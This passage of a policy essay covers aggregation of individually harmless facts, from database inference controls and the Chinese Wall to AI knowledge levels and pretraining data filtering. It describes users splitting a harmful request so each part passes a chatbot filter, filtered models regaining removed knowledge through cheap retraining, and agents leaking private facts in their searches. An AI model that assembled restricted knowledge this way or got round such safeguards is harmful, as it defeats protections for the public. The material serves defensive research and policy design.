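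The misses are of two kinds, and they call for different precautions. Design details follow from general principles, so a capable person or model can work them out again with enough effort. Deleting a blueprint delays this, but preventing it entirely would require withholding the principles too, which for most subjects would mean withholding a university education. Congress accepted a restriction close to that only for nuclear weapons, and even there officials presume that basic science is open.

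Current facts about a particular place or firm cannot be deduced from any theory. A model could be trained on everything about how companies close factories and still be unable to work out when Harrowby's lease ends, because Harrowby's managers might have signed for five years or for fifteen. Withholding such a fact from the model therefore works as long as nobody supplies it. Withholding also gets easier with time, since the lease date will be worthless once the plant has shut, whereas a weapon design that worked in 1967 would still work today.

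But facts of this kind are easy to supply. Even if the user doesn't provide Harrowby's lease date, a model with a search tool can find it in the company's annual report in seconds.

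## Tracking what a user or an AI agent has combined

Suppose a developer does not want her chatbot to help anyone work out when Harrowby's Ohio plant will close. She installs a filter that checks each question and blocks the dangerous ones. A user asks when the plant's lease ends. Then he asks how many jobs the company has advertised at each of its plants, and what the town planning board decided about the neighbouring lot. The filter allows all three questions because each answer is harmless on its own, but together the answers give the user every public fact in the analyst's notebook.

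A stricter filter would not help much, because one that blocked questions about leases would stop thousands of tenants, landlords and accountants along with this user. In the notation used for Quist's argument, a new item x adds D(A + x) − D(A) to the possible damage, where A is whatever this user already has. Nobody can calculate that difference from x alone, so anyone who wants to control how items are combined needs some record of A.

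### Aggregation and inference

People who design databases for classified information were working on this problem by the 1980s. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, in *NCSC Technical Report* (1996), surveyed their work for the National Computer Security Center, a US government body, and described two separate problems:

- Aggregation: a collection of items is more sensitive than any single item in it.
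- Inference: someone uses the items she is allowed to see to deduce one that she is not.

The usual example of aggregation comes from a 1989 paper by the computer scientist Teresa Lunt, *Aggregation and Inference: Facts and Fallacies*. An intelligence agency has a telephone directory in which every entry is unclassified, but the directory as a whole is classified. Ashby and colleagues pointed out that one first has to know what the agency hopes to protect, which might be the total number of staff, the number in a particular office, or the identities of a few special employees. Fifty names scattered across an agency of five thousand reveal very little about its size, but six names could be everyone in a small office.

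Limiting how much data a user can collect may not prevent her from inferring a protected fact, because she may need only two answers. Suppose a payroll database releases total salaries only for groups of three or more people. A user asks for the total for all ten people in an office and gets $900,000. She then asks for the total for everyone except the director and gets $700,000. Both answers follow the rule, but she can subtract one from the other to learn that the director earns $200,000.

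In some of these cases the sensitive fact is a link, such as which client pays for which project, and designers can protect it by putting the clients and projects in open tables and the link in a classified one. Ashby and colleagues thought this worked well, but they found no comparable solution where the sensitivity comes from quantity, as with the directory and the missile silos. A limit on entries per request fails because a user can make many small requests. Auditors can search the logs afterwards, but a patient user may collect entries too slowly for them to notice.

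A designer can also divide the data in advance. If more than 300 entries out of 1,000 would be sensitive together, the designer can split them into ten blocks of 100 and give each user access to three, so nobody has to count the entries each user has seen. But a user who needs one entry from a fourth block can't have it, and two users with no blocks in common can pool 600 entries.

### The Chinese Wall

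Financial firms have a similar problem with their own staff. An analyst who advises companies receives their confidential plans, and must not advise a company if he has inside knowledge of its competitor. The barrier that keeps such information apart is known as a Chinese wall. Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), worked out how a computer could enforce one:

1. File every item under the company it concerns.
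2. Put companies that compete with one another into the same conflict class.
3. Keep a table of which user has opened which item. At the start it is empty.
4. When a user asks for an item, allow it if he has already opened something about the same company, or if he has opened nothing in that company's conflict class.

Take a firm with three clients: Bank A, Bank B and an oil company. The banks form one conflict class, and the oil company is alone in another. A new analyst, Mara, makes four requests:

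| Mara asks for | She has already opened | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A's loan book | Nothing | Allow |
| The oil company's drilling plans | Bank A | Allow, because the two do not compete |
| Bank B's loan book | Bank A and the oil company | Refuse |
| Bank A's merger plans | Bank A and the oil company | Allow |

If Mara had started with Bank B, the computer would have refused her Bank A's files instead. Her access depends on which files she has already opened, whereas access under an ordinary security clearance depends on the person's level and the file's label. Two analysts of the same rank can therefore ask for the same file and get different answers.

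The firm also has to stop information from leaking through a shared file. Mara's colleague Tom works on Bank B and the oil company. If Mara copies Bank A's figures into the oil company's file, Tom can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore let a user write to a company's file only if she has no access to confidential files about any other company. Mara has access to two companies' files, so she can read both but write to neither. *On the Chinese Wall Model* (Kessler, 1992) found this rule very restrictive and loosened it by letting the conflicts change as people write, so that the computer adds walls where information has flowed.

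Brewer and Nash's model lets everyone read disguised information, from which the firm has removed any sign of which company it describes. Analysts can then compare an industry's companies without seeing their secrets. But the disguise works only if the information could describe enough different companies. If the firm holds information on only two banks, anyone who knows Bank A's figures will recognise the other set as Bank B's. Brewer and Nash knew that readers might infer the source but assumed that the disguise would hold, so their model deals with aggregation much better than with inference.

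According to the later chapter *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model*, T. Y. Lin found a major flaw in Brewer and Nash's original proof within the year. Brewer and Nash had also claimed that the standard military model of computer security, which compares a user's clearance with a file's label, could not correctly represent a Chinese wall. In *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, Sandhu (1992) disagreed and showed how to enforce one with the kind of model already used for classified data.

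In 1990 Catherine Meadows, a computer scientist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, extended the Brewer and Nash model to databases with several classification levels. In her version, the pieces of a sensitive collection replace the competing companies, so a person without clearance for the whole collection can open some pieces but not all. At Harrowby, a clerk who had opened the lease and the haulier's contract might then be unable to open the file that names the missile.

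In 1994, Amihai Motro, Donald Marks and Sushil Jajodia proposed that a database count the records each user has received from a sensitive collection and cut the user off at a threshold. It counts a record only once, however often the user looks it up, even if the user reaches it through different queries. If everyone in Division A works in Building 1, a user who has reached the limit for the building can't get the remaining records by asking about the division. Ashby and colleagues wrote that tracking everything a user had seen had until then "seemed insurmountable." The proposal worked only for a database with a single table and simple queries, and an official still had to choose the threshold for each collection.

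### Adding up privacy loss

The threshold is arbitrary because nobody has a unit for what a user learns from each record. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, provides one for the narrower problem of publishing statistics about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about a single member. The database adds a random error to each answer. In the payroll example, the user could still subtract one total from the other, but the errors would hide the director's salary.

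The privacy loss, written ε (epsilon), limits how much one person's record can affect an answer. If two copies of the database are identical except that one lacks your record, the probability of getting any given answer from one copy is at most e^ε times the probability of getting it from the other. When ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.105, so including your record can make an answer at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires larger errors in the answers.

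The basic composition rule is that privacy losses add up. After 100 queries at 0.1 each, the total is at most

100 × 0.1 = 10.

This is a weak guarantee, because e^10 is about 22,000. But it assumes that every answer gives away as much as it can about the same person, which is very unlikely when the errors are random. The advanced composition rule takes this into account. It allows a small probability δ (delta), roughly speaking, that the loss will be greater than the stated total. For k queries, the total is then

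ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

For 100 queries at 0.1 each, with δ set at 0.00001, the first part is about 4.80 and the second about 1.05, for a total of 5.85. The corresponding factor falls from 22,000 to about 350. For fewer than 29 queries at these settings, simple addition gives a lower total, so an analyst would use that instead.

The database owner can set a total in advance and stop answering when the queries have used it up. Unlike a Chinese wall, this total covers all users together, so it doesn't matter whether one person asks 100 questions or 100 people ask one each and share the answers. The guarantee also holds whatever the users already know from elsewhere, which a Chinese wall's does not.

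No comparable unit exists for hazardous knowledge, and Quist's units of damage were only an illustration. Differential privacy measures the effect of one record in a defined set of records, but no defined set of facts makes up the ability to build a weapon. The harm from a fact also depends on who receives it, since a missing step might be useless to a beginner but complete an expert's design. Hazardous facts also don't add up in any regular way. Ten explanations of the same principle are little more useful than one, while a coded message and its key are far more useful together than apart.

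Adding random errors to answers would not help much either. A chatbot that gave slightly wrong answers about chemistry would be a poor tutor. Differential privacy also deliberately preserves general conclusions, which may be the dangerous part when the subject is weapons. For example, a survey can show that smokers get more lung cancer while protecting the privacy of each smoker who took part.

### What an agent's searches give away

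An AI agent can reveal a combination of facts as well as receive one. Suppose a company gives an agent its internal files and a web search tool. The agent reads a private fact in the files, then searches the web for something related to it. The search provider receives the queries but not the files. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tested how much someone could learn from the queries alone.

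The researchers, working at the business software company ServiceNow, assembled 1,001 tasks. Each is a chain of two to seven questions, and most draw on both web pages and the files of fictional companies. The agent usually needs the answer to one question to look up the next. In one example, it searches the web twice for the 2020 growth in online traffic at the retailer Lee's Market. The private answer is 15 per cent, and the agent includes that figure in its next web search, which is for something else. An observer who reads the three queries together can work out how fast Lee's traffic grew.

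A second language model played the observer and tried to recover private facts from only the queries, in order. Gurung and colleagues counted a run as leaking if the observer got at least one fact fully or partly right. Across six models, the share of runs that leaked ranged from 9.7 per cent for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 42.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. On a stricter measure, which required the observer to state a complete fact without a guiding question, the range was 2.3 to 14.6 per cent. Gemma also solved the most tasks, so an agent can do well without leaking a lot.

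Telling the agent to be careful had mixed results. A warning in the instructions reduced Gemma's rate to 1.9 per cent but made no difference to StepFun-3.5-Flash, which stayed at about 40 per cent. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in two ways:

| Training | Tasks solved | Runs that leaked | Web searches per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
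| Rewards for task success alone | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Rewards for success and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

The model trained only for success searched more, which gave the observer more information, even though nobody had rewarded it for leaking. A company that improves its agent by measuring only finished work could also make it leak more without noticing.

For the privacy reward, the researchers trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a set of queries leaks private information. The classifier scores each batch of queries the agent sends, first alone and then together with other recent batches. The agent loses points if the batch leaks by itself or raises the probability for the whole set. This increase has the same form as D(A + x) − D(A), with estimated probability in place of damage. Both penalties mattered. When the agent was penalised only for batches that leaked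 by themselves, 15.1 per cent of runs leaked, and when it was penalised only for what a batch added to the others, 14.5 per cent did.

The trained agent mostly learned to leave out identifying details. The share of its queries naming the company fell from 42.9 to 16.8 per cent, and the share containing a percentage fell from 17.3 to 5.3 per cent. It still found the right web pages about as often as the model trained only for success.

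When a better observer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, replaced the original on a sample of 100 tasks, the privacy-trained agent's leakage rate was 14.3 per cent, compared with 7.3 per cent for the original observer. Opus also worked out what the agent was researching in about 76 per cent of runs. A company quietly considering a takeover may care more about hiding its interest than about hiding any figure in its files, and this training would not hide that interest well enough.

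The rates would probably be lower in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions that tempt an agent to put private facts into its searches, and their observer could read every query. They also trained only small models, and the tasks cover just three fictional companies. But the comparison between the two kinds of training is convincing, because the pattern was the same with both observers and mostly held in two other small models.

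### What tracking costs

Gurung and colleagues could read everything their agent sent. The provider of a public chatbot has a harder task, because users can split a harmful request into several harmless ones. To catch these users, the provider has to connect requests made at different times.

Tracking combinations means storing histories, possibly for a long time. The Harrowby analyst collected his five facts over an autumn, and a provider that deleted conversations after 30 days might never have had more than two of them on record at once. A user can also open a second account, or ask one company's chatbot about the lease and another's about the jobs. Brewer and Nash accepted that a computer can take account only of what a user has opened on it. A bank can tolerate that limit because its analysts log in under their own names and the confidential files are all on its systems. A chatbot provider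 often doesn't know who its users are, and most of the pieces are on the open web.

Even a complete history may not reveal much about a user's purpose. The analyst and a foreign spy could ask identical questions about Harrowby in the same order. A provider that blocked both would penalise the persistence that the SEC wanted to protect when it wrote Regulation FD.

A history kept to stop users from assembling sensitive information is also dangerous, because it is itself a sensitive collection of information about each user. Over a year, a person might ask a chatbot about a rash, a debt, a divorce and a protest march. Few of these questions would be embarrassing on their own, but together they reveal a lot about the person's health, finances, marriage and politics. A thief could steal the record, and a court could order the provider to hand it over.

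A provider could reduce this risk by recording less. For a few dangerous subjects, it could list the important pieces of information in advance. It could then delete each conversation and keep only a record of which listed pieces the account has received, much as Brewer and Nash's table shows which files a user has opened. But this would miss any piece that nobody thought to list, such as a caterer's contract.

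Tracking is easier with an AI agent inside one organisation. An analyst who has read Bank A's plans cannot forget them, but a firm can delete an agent's working memory and start a new copy for Bank B. This works only if the copies don't share notes and no employee reads both sets of results. In 1989, Brewer and Nash similarly insisted that the record follow the human user, because otherwise a user could open both banks' files by using a different program for each.

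### When the government buys the pieces

Federal agencies already combine lawful pieces of information about ordinary people on a large scale. They buy records from data brokers, without a warrant, that show where people go, what they browse and which apps they use. In 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of location history, and *Chatrie* extended that reasoning to shorter periods. Agencies maintain that these rulings cover only data they compel a company to produce, not data they buy.

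Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) illustrates the scale of the US military's commercial data purchases. US Special Operations Command reportedly bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day.

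The argument became more urgent in May 2026, when the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on its classified networks. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred using its models for mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon moved to exclude it from defence contracts, and Anthropic sued. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said the terms were unnecessary because law and policy already forbid mass surveillance of Americans. But the Pentagon does not count its bulk purchases of data as surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could turn "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and at massive scale.

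Before they had language models, agencies combined purchased data mostly by matching a name or telephone number that appeared in two datasets. Language models can also link records using text that contains no such identifier. In studies that Just Security cites, AI agents matched anonymous accounts to people's LinkedIn profiles and identified some interview participants whose identifying details researchers had removed. An analyst could also ask a model which people in the data probably hold a particular opinion. Some of the answers would be wrong, and a person on a watchlist may have no practical way to find out why they are on it.

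Agencies reasonably reply that anyone with enough money, including a foreign government, can buy the same records, so a ban on federal purchases would not take the data off the market. But a data broker cannot arrest anyone or refuse them a visa, so the same profile can do more harm when an agency holds it. The government's position is also hard to reconcile with its mosaic arguments under FOIA, because it treats an agency's purchase of individually harmless records about a reporter as if combining them made no difference.

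In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop agencies from buying certain data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate did not take it up. A policy framework from the same year calls for extra protection of "sensitive" commercial data but leaves each agency to decide whether a dataset qualifies, for example because it contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal information. An agency that applied this test to one dataset at a time would repeat the mistake of the chatbot filter, since ten datasets could each fall below the threshold and still identify someone when combined.

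Recording what government officials have combined would be easier to justify than doing the same for a chatbot's users, because officials log in under their own names, work on government-controlled systems, and have power over the people they look up. An inspector who read an analyst's searches in order could see when a series of routine queries had become a profile of one person.

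## Setting knowledge levels for an AI system

A developer who wants to limit what an AI system knows has six decisions to make. Researchers have published proposals, mostly about biology, that help with some of them. For the others, the developer has to extend the rules of securities law and classification policy to AI, and there is no record of how well that works.

| Decision | A reasonable choice | Origin |
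|---|---|---|
| What to grade | Datasets before training, users at login, associations when the system answers | Published proposals for datasets and users; Quist's rule, extended to AI, for associations |
| Which reader to assume | An untrained person with the model's help and everything public | Extended from Quist and the SEC |
| Which levels | One for each different set of controls | Published proposal |
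| Who decides | Whoever assembles the data, then a reviewer with no stake in the product | Published proposal, adapted to a company |
| When a restriction ends | On a date set for each restricted item | Extended from Obama's order |
| How to appeal | To an independent body, with a deadline | Published proposal |

### What to grade

The obvious unit to grade is a single fact, such as the date when Harrowby's lease ends. Single facts are easy to label, but a filter on them misses combinations. Grading associations between facts catches more combinations, but only if someone thinks of each association in advance.

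A dataset is easier to control, since the developer decides once, before training, whether to include it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling datasets in biology, arguing that almost anyone can now get computing power and code, while biological data still takes money and expertise to produce. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares this proposal with a framework that Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello wrote for the biosecurity group NTI|bio, which instead bases access to a finished biological AI tool on the tool's risk.

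A grade that applies to everyone withholds the same knowledge from a vaccine researcher as from a terrorist. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes giving users different capabilities according to trust and need. Most developers will need more than one unit, because excluding a dataset does not stop a model from using facts that a user types in.

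### The reader to assume

Under securities law, the significance of a small fact depends on what it means to an ordinary investor, whereas Quist judged such a fact by what the best-informed expert could do with it. Using the ordinary reader as the standard makes sense when expertise is scarce. Quist treated expertise as something a compiler adds to the facts, and a capable model can now add it for anyone who asks. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes AI agents that combine harmless posts and public lists from unrelated websites into a profile that no single source contains. A developer who judged each item by what an untrained reader could do with it unaided would release items that the same reader could exploit with the model's help.

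Quist's standard therefore suits AI better, but it also restricts more than it did in 1991. Suppose a fact adds nothing to the damage a beginner could do and 5 units to the damage an expert could do. Once a model gives beginners the expert's reasoning, the fact adds 5 units for both. But if the model can already work out x from the public material A, then D(A) includes the damage from x, so D(A + x) − D(A) is zero and the developer gains nothing by withholding x.

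The developer also has to decide which adversary to assume. Quist had foreign intelligence services in mind, but they have their own analysts and models, so a limit on a commercial chatbot barely affects them. The limit matters for people who lack expertise, so a better assumption is a determined person with no special training who has the model and all public information but no stolen files.

The developer can test an item by asking the model the dangerous question first without the item and then with it, as the Army could do with its delivery records. Each new model needs its own test, because a newer model may be able to complete an inference with a fact that an older one could not use.

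### Levels, decisions and appeals

Bloomfield and colleagues have published the most complete scheme of levels. They grade data about pathogens by what an AI model could learn from it:

| Biosecurity data level | What a model could learn | Main condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs |
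| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics survive, spread between species or escape detection | Verified identity |
| 3 | What makes viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of each use, in a secure computing environment |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known ones | Screening in advance, in the same kind of environment |

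These five levels depend on a capability, which researchers can check by training one model with the data and another without it, whereas Obama's three depend on an official's estimate of damage. The scheme assumes that a model learns from data mainly about the subject of that data. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that some models already predict from genetic sequences alone how well a virus will thrive, and that the levels would need revising if models could generally learn this much from such limited data.

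Under the proposal, a scientist would grade her data before collecting it, ideally with a simple tool. A local committee would review the grade by a guaranteed deadline, and she could appeal to an independent body. A new Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, review the most worrying experiments and update the scheme regularly. The deadline and the appeal are meant to avoid problems seen at the National Institutes of Health, where committees can take months to decide who may see genetic data and scientists have little hope of overturning a refusal. The rules would cover both private and government-funded laboratories, but only data produced from now on.

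Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on this kind of data. But the backlog of classification appeals shows that a deadline accomplishes little without the staff to meet it.

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, grade conversations instead of data. They announced their system on 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Agency staff had spent a year testing what Anthropic's model Claude would reveal. They then wrote a list of signs that distinguish questions about building weapons from questions about reactors, medicine or policy, at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic. The company used the list to build a classifier that labels each conversation as concerning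 or benign.

The agency could not share its secrets with Anthropic, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that they used more than 300. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent.

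These percentages are consistent only if nearly three-quarters of the prompts were concerning, which leaves about 80 benign ones. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a hundred would have about a 45 per cent chance of flagging none of them. Almost every conversation in ordinary use is harmless, so most of that classifier's flags could be false.

Once the classifier was running, Anthropic found that it had wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. Combining items can therefore help clear a user as well as incriminate one.

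The US government has also begun to grade whole models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a framework the order describes as voluntary, developers can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Officials may share their assessments with developers, but the order provides no way to appeal.

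A company setting its own levels could borrow most of the biology proposal. The team that assembles a dataset would suggest a level, and a reviewer whose pay does not depend on the product would confirm or change it within a fixed number of days. Customers and researchers could appeal to an outside panel.

The reviewer should set each end date by estimating when the item will stop being useful to someone who wants to do harm. Obama's ten-year default is far too long for a power station's maintenance schedule and may be too short for the principle behind a weapon.

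### Four levels for an electricity-market assistant

Suppose a developer is building an assistant for economists who study electricity markets. One of the places it covers is Ansley, an invented city that needs 900 megawatts on a cold evening. A single transmission line can bring in 500. Three local power stations can add 250 (Coldbrook), 150 (Ferris Point) and 100 (Lode Hill). The developer sorts what the assistant might know into four levels:

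1. Textbook theory, such as why prices in a city rise when the line into it is full.
2. Published market rules, such as how the market operator decides which stations will run.
3. Current facts about named facilities and contracts, such as the weeks when Coldbrook will close for maintenance.
4. An evaluated ranking of weaknesses, showing which loss would leave Ansley shortest of power.

Securities law and classification policy agree about the lower levels and part company after that:

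| Level | Securities law | Classification policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Theory | Anyone may use it | Open |
| 2. Market rules | Anyone may use them | Open |
| 3. Current facts | An analyst may use public and immaterial facts, but generally not a material secret from an insider | An official may restrict facts the government controls if their release would do damage |
| 4. Ranking | An analyst may work it out from permitted facts, trade on it and sell it | An official may classify the government's version even if every fact in it is open |

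At level 3, the disagreement is about whether publication is a remedy. The listed company that owns Coldbrook has not announced Coldbrook's three-week closure in January. If the finance director tells one analyst the dates, and they are material, the company must publish them. The unfairness ends once everyone has them. But an official worried about sabotage would regard publication itself as the harm.

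Unlike classification policy, securities law also requires attention to how a fact was obtained. If a customer uploads Coldbrook's maintenance plan in confidence and the assistant uses it to advise a trader, the developer may have helped with insider trading, even though using the same maintenance dates from a public notice would be lawful. The label on each fact should therefore record who supplied it and on what terms, as well as how dangerous it is.

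At level 4, the doctrines give opposite answers. An analyst who ranks Ansley's weaknesses from public figures has done exactly the kind of work the SEC wanted to protect. An official would see an association between ordinary places and the city's survival. But the ranking takes only subtraction:

| If Ansley loses | Supply left | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| The transmission line | 500 MW | 400 MW |
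| Coldbrook | 750 MW | 150 MW |
| Ferris Point | 850 MW | 50 MW |
| Lode Hill | 900 MW | None |

Economists have an innocent reason to do the same subtraction. If the city cannot do without Coldbrook, Coldbrook's owner can demand almost any price, and a regulator needs to know that. An assistant that refused to do the calculation would fail at one of the main tasks economists use it for.

The developer can train the assistant on levels 1 and 2 without much worry. Level 3 facts belong in a separate library, each with its source and an end date, so that Coldbrook's January dates return to the open level in February. Under the keystone principle, the developer would look for one piece of the ranking to withhold. If the line's capacity is unpublished, that is the number to withhold. Without it, a user can see that Coldbrook is the biggest station but not whether losing it would leave anyone without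 power.

If all the figures are public, the developer has no such piece. The assistant could still decline to rank named facilities for the general public but rank them for verified staff of the market operator or the regulator. Economists could use last year's figures, or figures without names. Removing names would not help much here, because anyone who knows the region would recognise a city with one line and three stations. These choices are one way to apply the two doctrines, and another developer could reasonably give the economists more.

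### How well filtering works

The most direct way to enforce a level is to remove the restricted text before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) for biology that could be relevant to weapons. A program first searched each document for terms taken from about 24,000 documents on the subject, and passed more than 90 per cent without further review. A small language model then judged the rest. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training.

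The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns. Models trained on filtered text did much worse on questions about the removed subject than a model trained on the unfiltered text, with no observed loss in unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after training.

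The *Deep Ignorance* filter is a large improvement on a weak standard. Still, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone with the right text could reverse it for less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues had expected the text to be harder to obtain than the computing, since the dataset they used and its test questions had cost more than $200,000 to make. But a safeguard that depends on scarce text is weak wherever the text is easy to find. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict how proteins behave, and found that they could restore the lost skill in the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, for about $80.

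Filtering seems to work better on larger models, at least until someone retrains them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove models' knowledge of medicine while keeping their knowledge of biology. They deleted individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, which preserved more of the biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, handled medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Deleting whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to about a 30-fold reduction in computing.

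A model's ignorance lasts longer when filtering is combined with training steps that push the model away from the removed text. *DETER* (2026) tested this combination, and its largest model needed about 2.1 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.1 million after filtering alone. Even 2.1 million tokens is a tiny fraction of the model's training data.

These experiments removed broad fields, whereas a knowledge level often covers only a narrow part of one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review, concludes from existing work that filtering an entire scientific domain can produce a durable safeguard, but filtering a niche topic does not. Removing the topic after training is no easier, because the methods for doing so also damage useful knowledge. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large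 Language Models* (2026) attributes this damage to how close a model's representations of harmless and hazardous science are to each other. None of this work tested the removal of current facts like Coldbrook's maintenance dates.

### Facts that come back from fragments

Filtering every statement of a fact out of a model's training data can still leave evidence from which the model can infer it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance and direction between well-known cities and a place called only "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no statement gave the hidden city's name or country. The model could often answer "Paris" when asked afterwards what City 50337 was. Across five hidden cities, it gave the correct name 56 per cent of the time on average, without seeing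 the statements again or reasoning step by step.

The newer GPT-4 did better in every test the researchers ran on both models. They cautioned that they had written special training data full of clues and that the models struggled with harder puzzles, and they thought models of that time were unlikely to work out anything dangerous in this way. Those models are now several generations old. *Open Technical Problems* still treats it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved.

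The Ansley case shows how this could happen with ordinary data. Suppose the developer deletes every document that gives the transmission line's capacity but keeps the hourly records of prices and imports. Whenever the line is full, prices in the city differ from prices outside it, and imports in those hours never exceed 500 megawatts. A model that has learned the textbook theory could infer the limit from these records.

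A model can also memorise a passage from differing versions of it, which researchers at Imperial College London call "mosaic memory". In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), they planted made-up passages in training data, replaced some of the tokens in each copy, and measured how well someone could tell that the model had been trained on the original. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means certainty. Ten copies with four replaced tokens each scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ten exact copies. With about a third of the tokens replaced, the score was 0.68, higher than the 0.59 for one exact copy.

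Developers commonly delete exact duplicates from training data to prevent memorisation, but this leaves near-copies in place. Ntumba (2026), in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, reports on a study published in *Nature Communications* in January 2026, which found that a near-copy with a tenth of its text changed has 60 to 80 per cent of the effect of an exact copy. In real training data, passages with 1,000 exact duplicates also had more than 20,000 near-copies. A developer who wants to keep Coldbrook's gas contract out of a model must therefore also look for summaries, drafts and translations of it. Ntumba notes that a more aggressive filter also removes useful text.

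### Models trained on classified files

The Pentagon has reportedly discussed training language models on secret data. An intelligence agency that did this would have to decide how to classify the model. By analogy with the marking rules for documents and databases, a model trained on Secret files is at least Secret, and so is every answer it gives until someone reviews it. The model might even be Top Secret if it can combine the files to reveal something that none of them reveals alone.

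A level alone would not be enough, because agencies also divide secrets into compartments open only to people whose work requires access. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) quotes Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company. He says an analyst who works on Iraq should not read reports from agents in China, but a model trained on reports from both countries could answer her questions about either. Only people cleared for every compartment could safely use it, and hardly anyone is. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, calls the problem "kind of a Catch-22", because a model that has read too little can't do its job.

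The companies German describes avoid the problem by keeping secrets out of training. The analyst's question goes first to a library holding only documents she may read. The system passes the relevant ones to a commercial model on secure servers, which writes an answer. The system often erases the exchange when she finishes. Because the library is divided into levels and compartments, the model doesn't have to be. O'Brien and colleagues suggest something similar for dangerous science, with databases that a developer opens only to trusted users. The separation isn't perfect. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that a model's ordinary answers can carry traces of a secret in its context even when it correctly refuses to reveal the secret.

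Looking up documents may not replace deep familiarity with a subject, so other researchers store restricted knowledge in a removable part of the model. Roland and colleagues added small modules to a model and arranged its training so that most of what it learned about virology, cybersecurity or nuclear physics went into the module for that subject. Switching off a module removed most of the model's ability in that subject, about as effectively as filtering. One training run can therefore produce a version for each kind of user. Their largest model had 5 billion parameters, and they tested its resistance to retraining with only about half a million tokens.

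*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a similar method, with biology as the restricted subject. Under strict separation, even the full version of the model never became good at biology. A looser setting improved the full version but removed less biology knowledge from the restricted version.

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, designed knowledge levels for a model that anyone can download. A secret key rearranges about 5 per cent of the model's parameters, and only the rearranged model has the restricted knowledge. In one test, a small model recalled all 400 invented biographies with the key and none without it. The key resembles a security clearance, except that the developer cannot revoke it after it leaks.

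### Objections and replies

The first complaint is likely to come from people doing urgent, harmless work. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the biosecurity levels would have worked early in the pandemic, when laboratories everywhere needed data about a new virus that infected people. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This exception answers most of the objection, but someone has to recognise the outbreak first, and the most helpful research may be work done before it began. The exception should therefore take effect automatically, for example when a health authority declares an emergency, so that researchers don't have to wait for a board to meet.

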